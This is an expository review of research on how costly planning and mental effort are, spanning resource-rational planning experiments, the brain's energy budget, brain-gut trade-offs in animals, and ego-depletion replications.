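Testing these ideas on planning is harder because researchers usually can't see which possibilities a person considers. In 2022 a team including Thomas Griffiths and Falk Lieder reported four experiments that made much of this visible. In the first, participants moved a cartoon spider through a web of circles, three moves at a time. Each circle hid a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. Before moving, participants could click on circles to see what they held, starting next to the spider and working outwards, but they had to wait three seconds between clicks. Each click represented considering one future state, and the wait represented the time and effort that takes. The web had only eight possible routes, but participants could reveal the circles in more than 2.7 billion different sequences, so their clicks gave much more information about their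 planning than their moves did.

The researchers compared participants with a model that chose its clicks optimally, weighing the expected improvement in the route against the cost of clicking. They also tested 48 models built from heuristics. Each used one of three orders of search:

- *breadth-first*, which checks all the nearby circles before any that are further away;
- *depth-first*, which follows one path to its end before trying another;
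- *best-first*, which extends whichever path currently looks most promising.

Each model could also use any combination of four ways to limit planning, such as stopping at the first path that was good enough or abandoning a path after a large loss. Another model was *myopic*, meaning it valued each click as if it were the last one before moving.

On average, the 95 participants earned 0.92 points fewer per round than they could have with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than random clicking would have earned. They clicked on the most promising path at that point, or one tied for it, 81.5% of the time, compared with 51.7% for random clicking. The researchers tested each model on rounds they had not used to fit it. The optimal model best predicted the clicks of 45 participants, a version of best-first search 41, and other models the remaining nine. Best-first search was close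 to optimal in this web, so most participants' clicks fitted an optimal or nearly optimal strategy. The myopic model did poorly, as expected if some clicks are useful only in combination with others.

The second experiment varied where the large gains and losses could be. The best strategy was nearly breadth-first when only the first circle on each path could hold one, and nearly depth-first when only the last circle could. Participants changed their strategies accordingly. When the large amounts were at the end, they kept searching past small early losses to find them. People often neglect distant consequences in everyday life, and the researchers suggest that practice and immediate feedback may explain why the participants did not.

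In the third experiment, participants could click on any circle at any time. When the largest amounts were at the ends of the paths, they tended to start there and plan backwards. When the amounts were equally large everywhere, they still preferred to plan forwards. They clicked on a circle after the one leading to it 92.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% for the optimal model, though they lost little by doing so. In the fourth experiment, participants planned a road trip by typing in city names to look up hotel prices. They again planned mostly forwards, and broke this pattern more often when doing so was more valuable. The optimal model predicted behaviour better than the best combination of heuristics in seven of the eight environments across the four experiments.

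These experiments are good evidence that people search in a different order and stop at a different point depending on the situation, but weaker evidence about how often people plan in everyday life. Everything participants revealed stayed on the screen, the webs were small, and the result of every move was certain. Participants also knew that looking ahead was the point of the game. Calculating the optimal strategy takes much more computation than playing the game, and the researchers didn't explain how people come so close to it.

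*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* applies similar reasoning to problems too large to search completely, treating planning as a balance between accuracy and effort. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* applies it to how players use their clocks. People are less than perfectly efficient in all of this work. Lieder and Griffiths report that in an earlier planning task people achieved about 86% of the best possible balance between decision quality and time, and chose the same next step as the optimal strategy only about 55% of the time. For choices between gambles, Lieder gives a figure of at most 88%.

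### Making search cheaper

A mind can also save computation by having goals, which simplify the problem it searches. A person who wants to reach the station can work backwards from it and ignore nearly everything else they might do that day. Lieder and Griffiths argue that an agent with unlimited computation would have no use for goals, because it could evaluate every possible outcome of every action. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* extends the idea to smaller goals within a task. It tested a model in which people choose subgoals that reduce the computation needed to plan, and the model predicted people's choices well in a large experiment. On this view, limited computation is part of why people pursue goals at all, although Lieder and Griffiths leave a full justification to future work.

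A planner can also reduce computation by leaving things out. Someone crossing a cluttered kitchen needs to think about the chair in the way but not about every cup on the shelf. But choosing what to leave out creates a paradox, because finding out exactly how much a simplified picture would change the plan requires planning with the full picture, which is the computation the simplification was meant to save.

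Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, propose that people avoid the paradox by adding objects to their mental picture of a scene only when they need them. Their model starts with an almost empty picture. It repeatedly simulates the next part of a movement, checks the scene just ahead for obstacles, and adds any it finds. If an obstacle blocks the planned route, the model plans a new one from that point. It also gradually drops objects it added earlier.

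They compared this with *value-guided construal*, an earlier model in which people keep the objects that most improve the plan, with a penalty for each extra object. In one task, people planned a route through a grid with walls. In another, they predicted where a ball would land after falling through bumpers. The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with what people remembered or looked at, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

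| What the researchers measured | Just-in-Time | Value-guided construal |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for walls after planning | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Walls that people uncovered while planning, in two experiments | 0.88 and 0.95 | 0.65 and 0.74 |
| Memory for bumpers after predicting the ball's path | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Memory for bumpers in scenes designed to separate the models | 0.84 | −0.65 |

The models made very similar predictions for the memory results in the first and third rows, so those results hardly distinguish them. The last experiment is more informative, partly because Chen and colleagues kept the settings they had fitted to the previous one. The ball was sure to hit some bumpers, but these had no effect on which of five buckets it landed in. Other bumpers could change the outcome a great deal, but the ball would hit them only about half the time. People remembered the first kind better,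 which fits the idea that they store whatever the ball hits in their simulation, without first working out whether it matters.

Chen and colleagues also compared several methods on 40 randomly generated grids, with penalties for longer routes, more computation and more stored objects. Their model balanced the three best under most of the penalties they tried. Value-guided construal did better when there was no penalty for computation and only a small one for storing objects. Planning with every object in the picture did better when the penalty was high for computation and low for storage, because the planner didn't have to keep revising its route. The best way to plan therefore depends on which resource is scarce, but all of these methods still involve search.

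The tasks suited the model in some ways. The scenes were still, had few relevant objects and stayed visible throughout, so people could always look again. Chen and colleagues suggest that in a familiar town, people might instead start with landmarks they already know and use local checks to fill in the rest.

### Objections to the theory

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Lieder and Griffiths's article with commentaries by other researchers and a reply. Computer scientists had already recognised the problem that deciding how to think also takes thought. Sezener explains that finding the best sequence of computations is generally harder than solving the original problem. Making that choice efficiently would require a further decision about how to make it, and so on without end. A good reasoner that tried to plan its thinking perfectly could easily do worse than one that didn't plan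 it at all.

Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus argue that a serious version of the theory has to assume that people trade off effort against decision quality optimally. They think most readers can remember times when their own impatience did them serious and foreseeable harm. Lieder and Griffiths reply that no limited mind could make that trade-off perfectly every time. A resource-rational person would use a rule that takes little computation and works well on average to choose between ways of thinking, and would therefore sometimes think too little and sometimes too much.

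Lieder has proposed a model of such a rule. In this model, a person learns to predict from a problem's features how much reward each strategy will bring and how long it will take. They then multiply the predicted time by its opportunity cost, subtract the result from the predicted reward, and use the strategy with the highest total. Researchers have proposed similar cost-benefit rules for choosing between habit and planning. In Lieder's experiments, people who at first thought too little learned to think more, and people who thought too much learned to think less. *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?* (2022) describes an experiment designed to demonstrate such learning in a clicking task like the one with the spider. The experiment varied both the price of a click and the spread of the rewards.

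Learning ends the regress because most of the computation happens before the decision arises. But people should then be less efficient in unfamiliar situations, where they have had no chance to learn. Wei Ji Ma and Michael Woodford added in their commentary that people have limited experience of any environment, which may restrict how efficient their thinking can become.

Critics also asked whether a theory of this kind could explain any behaviour at all. Davis and Marcus pointed out that whatever the brain does is in some sense the best it can do given how it is built. They listed behaviour that is hard to see as a sensible use of limited mental resources, such as drunk driving, fatal selfie attempts, and parachutists forgetting to pull the ripcord. Eric Mandelbaum and colleagues described an illusion in which people lift a 250-gram box, then lift it together with two 30-gram boxes of the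 same size, and report that the single box felt heavier. Limited resources might explain why people fail to notice a difference in weight, but here they perceive the lighter load as heavier.

Lieder and Griffiths answer that a few bad decisions can't refute a claim about average performance, and that human memory may be better suited to the problems our ancestors faced than to modern ones. To explain the illusion, they built a model that estimates the volume and density of the boxes separately, pulls both estimates towards typical values, and multiplies them to get a weight. The single box comes out heavier, as it does in the illusion. This shows that rational inference could produce the illusion, but it also illustrates the critics' complaint that a theorist can find a rational model for almost anything after seeing the result.

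Their more basic reply is that they use optimality to generate hypotheses and do not claim that people are optimal. They accept a point from another commentator, Dobromir Rahnev, that even a long series of successful models would show only that assuming optimality is useful. This limits what the theory can contribute to the question about search. Simple arithmetic is enough to show that search is sometimes worth the computation it takes, but only experiments can show whether people search on those occasions.

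The strongest practical objection is that researchers can choose which limits on thinking to assume after seeing the behaviour. Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs noted that models of decision-making limit time, models of memory limit storage, and models of reasoning limit the number of variables a person considers. With so much freedom, a researcher might always find some limit that makes a mistake look sensible. Bates, Sims and Jacobs would prefer a single limit for all these models, on how much information a system can carry. Cvetomir Dimov explained that measuring the real limits has been slow because behaviour in any experiment depends on several mental processes at once, which makes it hard to isolate the limits of one.

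Ma and Woodford pointed out that some models give the mind a fixed amount of a resource, while others let it use more at an increasing penalty. The two kinds of model make different predictions when the environment changes. Developers face a similar choice between capping a network's computation and penalizing each step.

Lieder and Griffiths reply that minds do face different kinds of limit, such as limited time and limited memory. They want researchers to measure these limits independently where possible, and otherwise to test a model on behaviour that they didn't use to build it. They also concede that uncertainty about the limits can make the models hard to prove wrong. The spider experiments only partly meet this standard. The researchers set the three-second wait themselves, but they inferred how burdensome each participant found it from that person's clicks. The results are therefore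 better evidence about which possibilities people consider than about whether they plan the right amount. To test whether they do, researchers would need to know how burdensome planning is before observing how much people plan.

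## What brain tissue costs, and what thinking adds

An adult's brain makes up about 2% of body weight but uses about 20% of the energy the body needs at rest. That is more than ten times what its weight would suggest, according to Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025) in *The metabolic costs of cognition*. In early childhood, while the brain is still forming and reshaping its connections, its share can reach half. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka (2025), in *Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap*, put the peak at almost 45%, at around age five.

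Keeping a brain takes energy, and using it to think takes some extra energy. Only the extra energy bears on whether an animal that already has a brain should stop and plan. People often conclude from figures on the brain's energy use that thinking must use a lot of energy, and that evolution would have discouraged any thinking without a clear use. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka argue that this conclusion confuses the two amounts.

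### Where the energy goes

Neurons use energy even when they are silent, to maintain an electrical charge across their outer membranes (the resting potential), repair themselves and replace their parts. Signalling takes more energy, mostly at the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. Jamadar and colleagues give separate energy budgets for grey matter, which contains the cell bodies and local connections, and white matter, which consists mainly of the long fibres between distant regions.

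| Use of energy | Grey matter | White matter |
|---|---|---|
| Signalling | 70% | 18% |
| Maintaining resting potentials | 20% | 58% |
| Other upkeep of the cells | 11% | 24% |

The figures for grey matter add up to 101% because of rounding. Transmission across synapses alone takes 49% of its budget.

Much of the 70% of grey matter's energy that goes to signalling is used even when a person has nothing in particular to do. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka point out that most neurons keep firing at some baseline rate whatever the conditions, even in the areas that first receive signals from the senses. The brain also has to regulate the heartbeat, breathing and hormones. And when people stop working on a task, their minds usually wander, which uses memory and imagination.

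### An hour of hard thought

Jamadar and colleagues report that deliberate, goal-directed thinking raises the brain's consumption of glucose, its main fuel, by only about 5%. They put the brain's total power at about 17 watts. If we round this up to 20 watts, the increase is 1 watt, or 0.86 kilocalories (the "calories" on food labels) per hour, on top of the roughly 17 kilocalories the brain would have used anyway. The brain accounts for a fifth of the body's resting energy use, so the whole body uses about 1% more.

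Physical activity takes far more energy than thinking. According to Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka, walking slowly roughly doubles the body's resting energy use. If a resting body uses 100 watts, 36 seconds of slow walking takes as much extra energy as an hour of hard thought. Spending an hour planning a walk would therefore save energy overall if the plan shortened the walk by a minute, although the walker would lose 59 minutes. Jamadar and colleagues cite evidence that people spend longer planning actions that are physically demanding.

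Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau (2026) state in *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?* that about 80% of the brain's energy maintains its baseline state, while the other 20% goes to local operations, whose energy use varies with mental demand. This appears to contradict the 5% figure, because 20% of a 20-watt brain's power is 4 watts rather than 1.

The two percentages can both be right because they measure different things. The 20% covers all the activity that varies, some of which continues at rest. The 5% is the difference between the brain's total energy use during a task and at rest. Otto and colleagues describe operating energy use as brief and specific to particular regions, and an increase in one region often comes with a decrease elsewhere. For example, when a person turns from daydreaming to mental arithmetic, activity falls in the *default mode network*, a set of regions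 that are usually more active at rest.

Suppose that variable activity uses 3 watts during the daydream, and that the arithmetic adds 2 watts in some regions and removes 1 watt from others. Variable activity would then use 4 watts, or 20% of the brain's total, but only 1 watt more than during the daydream. The division between regions is invented. Even if variable activity used no power at rest, an hour of hard thought at 4 watts would add less than 3.5 kilocalories.

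### How firm the measurements are

Few studies have measured how a task changes the whole brain's energy use, and Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka report results ranging from no significant change to an increase of about 10%. By their estimate, a task can raise energy use in a single region by up to about 50%. Regional consumption of oxygen and glucose rarely changes by more than 25%, but some studies have found that lactate, another substance involved in energy production, more than doubles. A researcher who measured only the busiest region could therefore greatly overestimate the effect on the whole brain.

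Measuring the whole body's energy use avoids this problem because it includes any drop elsewhere. Measured this way, reading, writing and studying use 0% to 50% more energy than lying still. Most of the difference comes from posture, since reading in a chair uses little or no more energy than just sitting there.

Chess is a useful case because players look ahead. When researchers measured professionals in a laboratory, playing a match did not take significantly more energy than sitting and resting, despite a popular claim that players burn 6,000 kilocalories a day during tournaments. Players may still lose weight at tournaments, but Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka think stress is a more likely reason than thought. A 1% rise would be easy to miss in a whole-body measurement, so the result is evidence only that chess takes little extra energy.

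The results of the brain studies also depend on what counts as rest. Looking at a picture may seem to take more energy when compared with closing the eyes than with looking at a blank screen. The typical experiment compared watching lights with not watching them, which is quite different from planning. A common kind of brain scan tracks a radioactive substance similar to glucose, but it shows only the first steps in the breakdown of glucose, according to Jamadar and colleagues.

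Some kinds of thinking probably take more energy than others. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka report that, in studies that followed people over time, energy use was typically highest while they were learning a completely new skill and could fall to the baseline after training. Unpredictable images raised oxygen use in the relevant regions by around 10% compared with predictable ones. Planning in an unfamiliar situation could therefore take more energy than the average, and practice might reduce the amount.

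Nearly all of this evidence comes from mammals. Flies that form long-term memories can be less likely to survive when food is short, and Otto and colleagues note that starving fruit flies stop forming the kind of memory that takes the most energy. Reptiles might also save energy by thinking less. They can stay still for long periods, which lets their bodies cool and their neurons fire more slowly. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka know of no study that has directly tested whether reptiles save energy this way.

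It is also unclear why mammals don't switch their brains to a low-energy state when they have nothing to do. Some of the background activity may protect neurons from toxic by-products, and it may also make quick thinking possible. Jamadar and colleagues describe an analysis in which a much quieter brain would use less energy at rest but would be slow to start a task. If that is right, some of the energy the brain uses at rest keeps it ready to think, and the 5% figure doesn't include that energy.

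### Two explanations for expensive brains

If using a brain takes little extra energy, the harder question is how animals get enough energy to maintain one. Brain tissue needs about 22 times as much energy as the same amount of muscle, according to Live Science's *Costs of 'Expensive' Human Brain Still Up For Debate*. An animal also can't reduce the energy it gives its brain during a famine, and interruptions tend to cause lasting harm, as van Schaik, Song and colleagues (2023) explain in *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes*. An animal therefore has to be able to feed its brain even when food is scarcest.

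The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, but the two species use similar amounts of energy at rest for their body weight. Aiello and Wheeler (1995), in *The expensive-tissue hypothesis*, proposed that a smaller gut freed the energy for the larger brain. The gut and liver use as much energy as the brain, and of the organs that use a lot of energy, only the gut is markedly small in humans.

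An animal with a small gut needs food that is easier to digest. In *Brains and guts in human evolution*, Aiello later described the move to a better diet, with more animal products, as a "prime releaser" of brain growth. The better diet allowed the brain to grow but was not necessarily why a larger brain was useful.

The broader *expensive-brain hypothesis*, which Karin Isler and Carel van Schaik proposed in 2009, holds that an animal can support a larger brain by taking in more energy or by using less for other demanding functions, including digestion, movement, growth and reproduction. Under this hypothesis, a smaller gut is only one of several ways to provide that energy. Isler suggests in National Geographic's *Did humans trade guts for brains* that humans may also have saved energy by growing slowly and walking on two legs.

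### Breeding fish for bigger brains

The most direct test of a trade-off between brain and gut used guppies, small fish that breed quickly. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2015) describes the breeding experiment. The researchers started with three separate stocks of 75 pairs, let each pair breed, then killed the parents and weighed their brains. In each stock, they bred one line from the offspring of parents with large brains for their body length, and another from the offspring of parents with small ones.

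After two generations, brains were 9% larger relative to body size in the large-brained lines than in the small-brained lines. The large-brained fish also had smaller guts, by 8% in females and 20% in males, and fewer offspring. Because the researchers selected only for brain size, these differences are stronger evidence of a trade-off than a correlation across wild species would be.

Kotrschal and colleagues then tested whether the large-brained fish made up for their smaller guts. They found no significant difference in how much the fish ate or how efficiently they digested their food, though the digestion test used only six samples per group. Large-brained females grew more slowly during their first ten weeks, but by age two there was no significant difference in body size. *Large brains, short life* reports another experiment on fish from these lines, in which the large-brained fish died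 earlier. Previous work had found that they had a weaker innate immune response.

The benefit to the fish is less clear. In *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defend their finding that large-brained females did better in a learning task, after Healy and Rowe challenged their interpretation. By the fifth generation, the large- and small-brained lines differed by 15.4% in relative brain size and 11.9% in number of neurons. But *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning test* found no such link in 96 females from the seventh generation, using a test in which the experimenter repeatedly switches which choice brings a reward. A larger brain takes more energy to build and keep, but doesn't necessarily change how an animal solves a given problem.

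Wild fish provide some support for the trade-off. *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis* (Tsuboi, Husby and colleagues, 2014) compared 54 species of cichlid fish from Lake Tanganyika in East Africa. Species with larger brains tended to have shorter guts, after allowing for body mass, sex, diet, habitat depth and shared ancestry. If the fitted slope is read directly, a gut twice as long went with a brain only about 1% lighter.

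Tsuboi and colleagues also found that large-brained cichlid species invest more in each of their young, laying larger eggs and providing care for longer. They did not find that these species laid fewer eggs. They also found no link between brain size and how deep a species lives, which they used as a stand-in for metabolic rate because deeper-living fish tend to use less energy at rest.

### No brain-gut trade-off in mammals

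The gut explanation fits mammals less well, though they are the group that Aiello and Wheeler wanted to explain. Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler tested it in *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size* (2011), using organ measurements from 100 mammal species, including 23 primates. Live Science reports that they found no correlation between brain size and gut size in their 191 samples. Mammals did tend to have either a relatively large brain or a lot of fat, but not both.

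Results for other groups are mixed. Tsuboi and colleagues note that studies of birds and bats had also found no correlation, although an earlier reanalysis of Aiello and Wheeler's primate data had supported the hypothesis. *The Expensive-Tissue Hypothesis in Vertebrates* (Huang, Yu and Liao, 2018) lists the Omei wood frog and the guppy among the species in which larger brains go with smaller guts. These results fit the broader hypothesis better, since different animals may save energy in different places, but allowing savings almost anywhere also makes that hypothesis harder to refute.

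After the guppy experiment, Aiello warned in National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* against extending its conclusion to other animals, and asked for similar work on mammals such as mice. *Brain size, gut size and cognitive abilities* (Goncerzewicz, Górkiewicz and colleagues, 2022) later reported a similar study on mice, but with lines bred for metabolic rate instead of brain size. Some lines were bred for a high or low rate at rest and others for a high maximum rate during exertion, and the study also included unselected lines.

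The mice with a high resting metabolic rate had larger guts, livers, hearts and kidneys, but their brains were not significantly larger. They still learned faster which of two bottles held sugar water, and learned faster to avoid a bitter one. Connections between neurons in their hippocampus, a region involved in memory, also strengthened more after stimulation. The high and low lines had no replicates, so chance differences between them are harder to rule out, but Goncerzewicz and colleagues calculated that the difference in how much these connections strengthened was far larger than chance would produce.

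This experiment is evidence against a simple link between energy use and brain size. An animal that uses more energy may have neurons that adapt more readily, without having a larger brain. If so, pressure to save energy could make a brain worse at learning without making it smaller.

### Paying for a brain before it works

The energy problem is especially hard for young animals, because a growing brain uses a lot of energy before it is developed enough to help them find food. Van Schaik and colleagues call this the *bootstrapping problem* and argue that parents solve it by providing the energy through eggs, pregnancy, milk, food or warmth.

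They bring together evidence from several groups of animals:

- In 1,176 species of bird, the length of time that parents provide for their young was strongly linked to adult brain size.
- Birds whose young hatch helpless, and depend on their parents for food, have larger brains as adults than birds whose young feed themselves from the start.
- In mammals, brains are larger where others help the mother by feeding or carrying the young. Help from the father has a stronger link with brain size than help from others.
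- Sharks and rays that feed their young beyond what the yolk provides have larger brains, but the link disappears in the largest species.

The timing of brain growth also fits. In mammals, the brain has largely finished growing by weaning, and across vertebrates its growth often slows sharply when parents stop providing energy. Isler applies this idea to humans in Medical Xpress' *No need to shrink guts to have a larger brain* (2011). Ape mothers raise their young without help and can have only one every five to eight years. Human mothers share childcare, so they can have children more often, even though those children have very large brains.

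Most of this evidence for the expensive-brain hypothesis, which van Schaik helped develop, is correlational. He and his colleagues acknowledge that the influence could run in both directions, because larger brains may also make animals better parents. Still, the bird data suggest that energy supply matters a great deal. Once the researchers accounted for parental provisioning, brain size had almost no link with group size or the length of social bonds, which other theories treat as reasons for evolving a large brain.

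### What this implies about search

Energy limits how much brain an animal can build and maintain, but saving energy is little reason to leave that brain idle. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka similarly think that selection probably acts more strongly on the structure of the brain than on how eagerly animals use it.

Suppose that the circuits an animal needs for planning make up a tenth of a 20-watt brain and use energy at the brain's average rate. They use 2 watts day and night, or about 41 kilocalories a day. Two hours of hard planning adds less than 2 kilocalories. Animals in a lineage that never evolved the circuits would each save 41 kilocalories a day, but an animal that has them saves almost no energy by not using them.

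Hard thinking adds little to the brain's energy use, so the brain's large energy requirement is weak evidence that planning would survive a heavy penalty on each use. For the same reason, people who expect a penalty on computation to remove search cannot assume that animals rely on habits to save energy. Habits might save time or free mental capacity for something else, and these benefits could be large even when the energy saving is tiny. The time and mental capacity that hard thinking takes up may also help explain why it feels unpleasant.

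Energy can still affect search indirectly, through the way brains are built. Communication over long distances in the brain can take up to 35 times as much energy as local computation, according to Jamadar and colleagues, and most connections are short. *Considering metabolism in cognitive models* (2025), an LMU Munich report on work by Philipp Haueis and David Colaço, explains that thin nerve fibres use less energy per bit of information than thick ones but carry it more slowly. A brain that saves energy this way will take longer over any chain of steps that depends on those fibres. Pressure to save energy could therefore discourage long lookahead by making it slow, even if the thinking itself uses little extra energy.

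The argument that limited energy prevents search is weakest where it relies on brain size. Van Schaik and colleagues note that larger brains also go with richer senses and finer control of movement, and none of these studies measured how much brain tissue an animal needs for planning. So they can't show whether the energy needed just to maintain that tissue keeps many species from evolving the ability to plan.

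The breeding experiments also distinguish less clearly than the human measurements between the effects of having brain tissue and the effects of using it. Large-brained guppies might live shorter lives because the extra tissue needs constant upkeep, or because they use it more. Using an extra 1% of the body's energy to think matters little to a well-fed person, but it could affect the evolution of animals that regularly come close to starving.

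## Why mental effort feels costly

People will give up money, and sometimes accept pain, to avoid a task that makes them think hard. It isn't obvious why, because hard thinking takes little extra energy. Effort may feel bad because the brain is running out of something, in which case other systems with a limited supply might face a similar pressure. Another possibility is that it feels bad because the brain has other things to do, and a system with nothing else to do might not face that pressure.

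### What people give up to avoid it

Researchers often study effort with the *N-back task*. Letters appear one at a time, and participants press a button to show whether each letter matches the one N places earlier. In the sequence K, T, K, the last letter is a match in the 2-back version but not in the 1-back version. As N rises, people have to remember more letters in order, while still dropping the oldest and ignoring letters that match at the wrong distance.

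In *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013) had 25 young and 25 older adults practise several levels of the n-back, a working-memory task, then offered them money to repeat some. Participants chose between $2 for a harder level and a smaller amount for the 1-back. After each choice, the researchers adjusted the smaller amount until the two offers were about equally attractive. On average, young adults valued $2 for the 4-back as highly as $0.98 for the 1-back, so they would give up $1.02 to avoid the harder level. Older adults would give up $1.60.

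People also make more mistakes on the harder levels. *A Timeline of Cognitive Costs in Decision Making* (Schulze, Aka and colleagues, 2025) warns that a wish to avoid errors can look like a wish to avoid effort. Westbrook and colleagues told participants that their pay depended on keeping up their effort, not on how well they did. The harder levels were still less attractive after the researchers controlled for accuracy and response time. A wish to avoid errors is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, although people may dislike making errors even when they lose no money.

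*Forced choices reveal a trade-off between cognitive effort and physical pain* (Vogel, Savelson and colleagues, 2020) used pain instead of money. Its 39 volunteers repeatedly chose between 20 seconds of the N-back and 20 seconds of heat on the forearm. The researchers adjusted the temperatures and the speed of the letters to each person. Participants chose the heat more often as N rose, and about 28% of the time overall. Vogel and colleagues give the same figure for the most extreme pairing, the 4-back against pain set at 80 on a scale of 100. There was no penalty for wrong answers, so participants could have avoided both the effort and the pain by choosing the task and ignoring the letters. But they performed above chance at every level, so they seem to have taken choosing the task as agreeing to try.

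Escaping effort was less urgent than escaping pain. People were quicker to choose the task when the heat was more painful, but they weren't quicker to choose the heat when the task was harder. In the money experiment, some participants always chose the easier level and others always chose the harder one. Some people also do Sudoku for fun, and an explanation of effort has to account for both this and the differences between people.

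### Depletion and glucose

In 1998 Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed that self-control, which includes overriding impulses and habits, draws on a limited resource. Using it for one task would leave less for the next, an effect they named *ego depletion*. In 2007 Gailliot and colleagues argued that the resource was glucose. They reported that acts of self-control lowered blood glucose, that people with less glucose after one task did worse on the next, and that a glucose drink removed this impairment. If deliberation also used glucose, people would have good reason to save it for important decisions.

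Robert Kurzban, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, objected that the amounts of energy involved were far too small. According to Medical Xpress's *Contrary to Popular Models, Sugar Is Not Burned by Self-Control Tasks* (2010), he calculated that a 1% rise in the whole brain's energy use would burn an extra 0.0125 food calories over a five-minute task. Even a 10% rise, twice what Jamadar and colleagues report for hard thinking, would burn well under 0.2 extra calories, which is about the energy in a tenth of a Tic Tac.

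Kurzban also re-examined the 2007 data and found that they did not show glucose falling in people who performed the self-control tasks (reported in UPI, 2010).

Sugar is a reward as well as a fuel, which could also explain the drink's effect. In an experiment by Molden and colleagues, which Kurzban describes in *Wontpower*, people did a self-control task and then rinsed their mouths with a sweet solution and spat it out. Glucose improved their later performance, but an artificial sweetener did not. *Can we stick a fork in the “glucose-as-willpower-fuel” model?* describes a paper by Martin Hagger and Nikos Chatzisarantis on the same problem. Glucose that people spit out provides almost no fuel, so it probably helps by making them expect a reward.

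Fuel can still matter in other circumstances. *Mental Work Requires Physical Energy* (2018) argues that the supply of glucose could limit thinking. Christie and Schrater (2015), in *Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources*, note that low blood sugar impairs demanding mental tasks before simple movements, but accept that hard thinking lowers blood glucose far too little to cause such impairments. They suggest that the resource is glycogen, glucose stored in the cells that support neurons, which could run low in one part of the brain without much effect on blood glucose.

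In their model, the brain conserves its glycogen store, so people may avoid effort long before it runs out. This would also explain why people try harder for a larger reward. But in rats with almost no glucose left in the brain, glycogen helped to sustain brain activity for two hours. The store is therefore unlikely to run out during a ten-minute experiment on people with normal blood sugar, though it might matter over a working day.

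### Does self-control run down?

The larger problem for depletion theory is that large experiments have mostly failed to reproduce the original effect. Psychologists measure such effects with *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. In *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) recall that their earlier analysis of published studies gave a *d* of 0.62. With an effect that size, a randomly chosen rested person would outperform a randomly chosen depleted one about 67% of the time. Another analysis concluded that a bias among small studies had inflated the figure and that the corrected effect was close to zero.

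Groups of laboratories then ran the same experiments together and published the combined results, whatever the outcome. Hagger led one such project, *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect*, and *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021) describes another. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) reported the largest in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*.

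| Project | Laboratories | Participants | d | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* | 23 | 2,141 | 0.04 | No |
| *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* | 12 | 1,775 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Vohs and colleagues | 36 | 3,531, of whom 2,461 counted in the main analysis | 0.06 | No |

At a d of 0.06, a rested person would outperform a depleted one in about 52% of pairs. Still, the true effect may not be exactly zero. Excluding participants who might have answered at random raises the 12-laboratory estimate to 0.16, and including every participant makes the 36-laboratory estimate statistically significant, at 0.08. All these estimates are far below 0.62.

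Defenders of the theory replied that the 23 laboratories had not properly depleted their participants. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, a commentary on that project, pointed to its version of a task in which people cross out the letter e. In the original version, participants first formed a habit of crossing out every e, then had to override it to follow more complicated rules. The 23 laboratories used the complicated rules without first building the habit.

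Vohs and colleagues dealt with this objection. In 20 of their laboratories, everyone crossed out every e on one page. On a second page, half kept crossing out every e, while the others followed new rules about nearby vowels. The researchers then measured how long people kept trying to trace figures, some of them impossible. In the other 16 laboratories, participants wrote about a recent trip for five minutes, and half had to avoid every word containing an A or an N. Everyone then answered questions that take careful thought to answer well, such as how many seeds a watermelon has.

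Participants given the harder first task rated it as much more effortful (d = 1.64) and felt somewhat more tired, but they reported about as much motivation for the second task as the others did. In the version of the experiment with a writing task, the difference in felt effort was huge (d = 3.09), but later performance barely differed (d = 0.01). In the version where participants crossed out letters, the differences were 0.46 in effort and 0.12 in performance. The two performance figures are too close to tell apart statistically, but if effort used up a resource, the writing task should have reduced later performance more.

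A task can therefore feel very hard without leaving people noticeably less able to do the next one. This is strong evidence against the idea that mental effort draws on a supply that runs low within minutes. It doesn't rule out changes over a longer period, because the demanding tasks lasted only five to eight minutes.

### Glutamate after a day of hard work

In 2022, Wiehler and colleagues gave one group demanding mental tasks and another group easier versions over a workday of six and a quarter hours. They used magnetic resonance spectroscopy, a scan that estimates the concentrations of chemicals in part of the brain, to measure several chemicals, including *glutamate*. Neurons use glutamate to signal to each other, but it can kill them if too much collects outside the cells.

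During the last 75 minutes, the ratio of glutamate to a reference chemical was 10–11% higher in the demanding group's lateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in control. The groups did not differ in a visual region. Wiehler and colleagues proposed that hard mental work releases glutamate faster than the brain can clear it, which makes exerting control harder as the day goes on. If so, fatigue would be a sign of glutamate buildup rather than a lack of energy.

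Möller (2022), in *Considerations on gradual glutamate accumulation related to cognitive task performance*, argues that the scan can't have detected a build-up of glutamate outside the cells. A 10% rise in glutamate corresponds to about 1 millimole per litre, averaged over the tissue. The space outside the cells makes up only about a fifth of the cortex, so if all the extra glutamate were there, its concentration would be about 5 millimoles per litre, compared with a normal level of about 0.003. Participants could not have had nearly that much, because a few hundredths of a millimole per litre can kill neurons within minutes. Even if every synapse released glutamate at once, Möller estimates that the measured total would rise by only 0.15%, too little for the scanner to detect.

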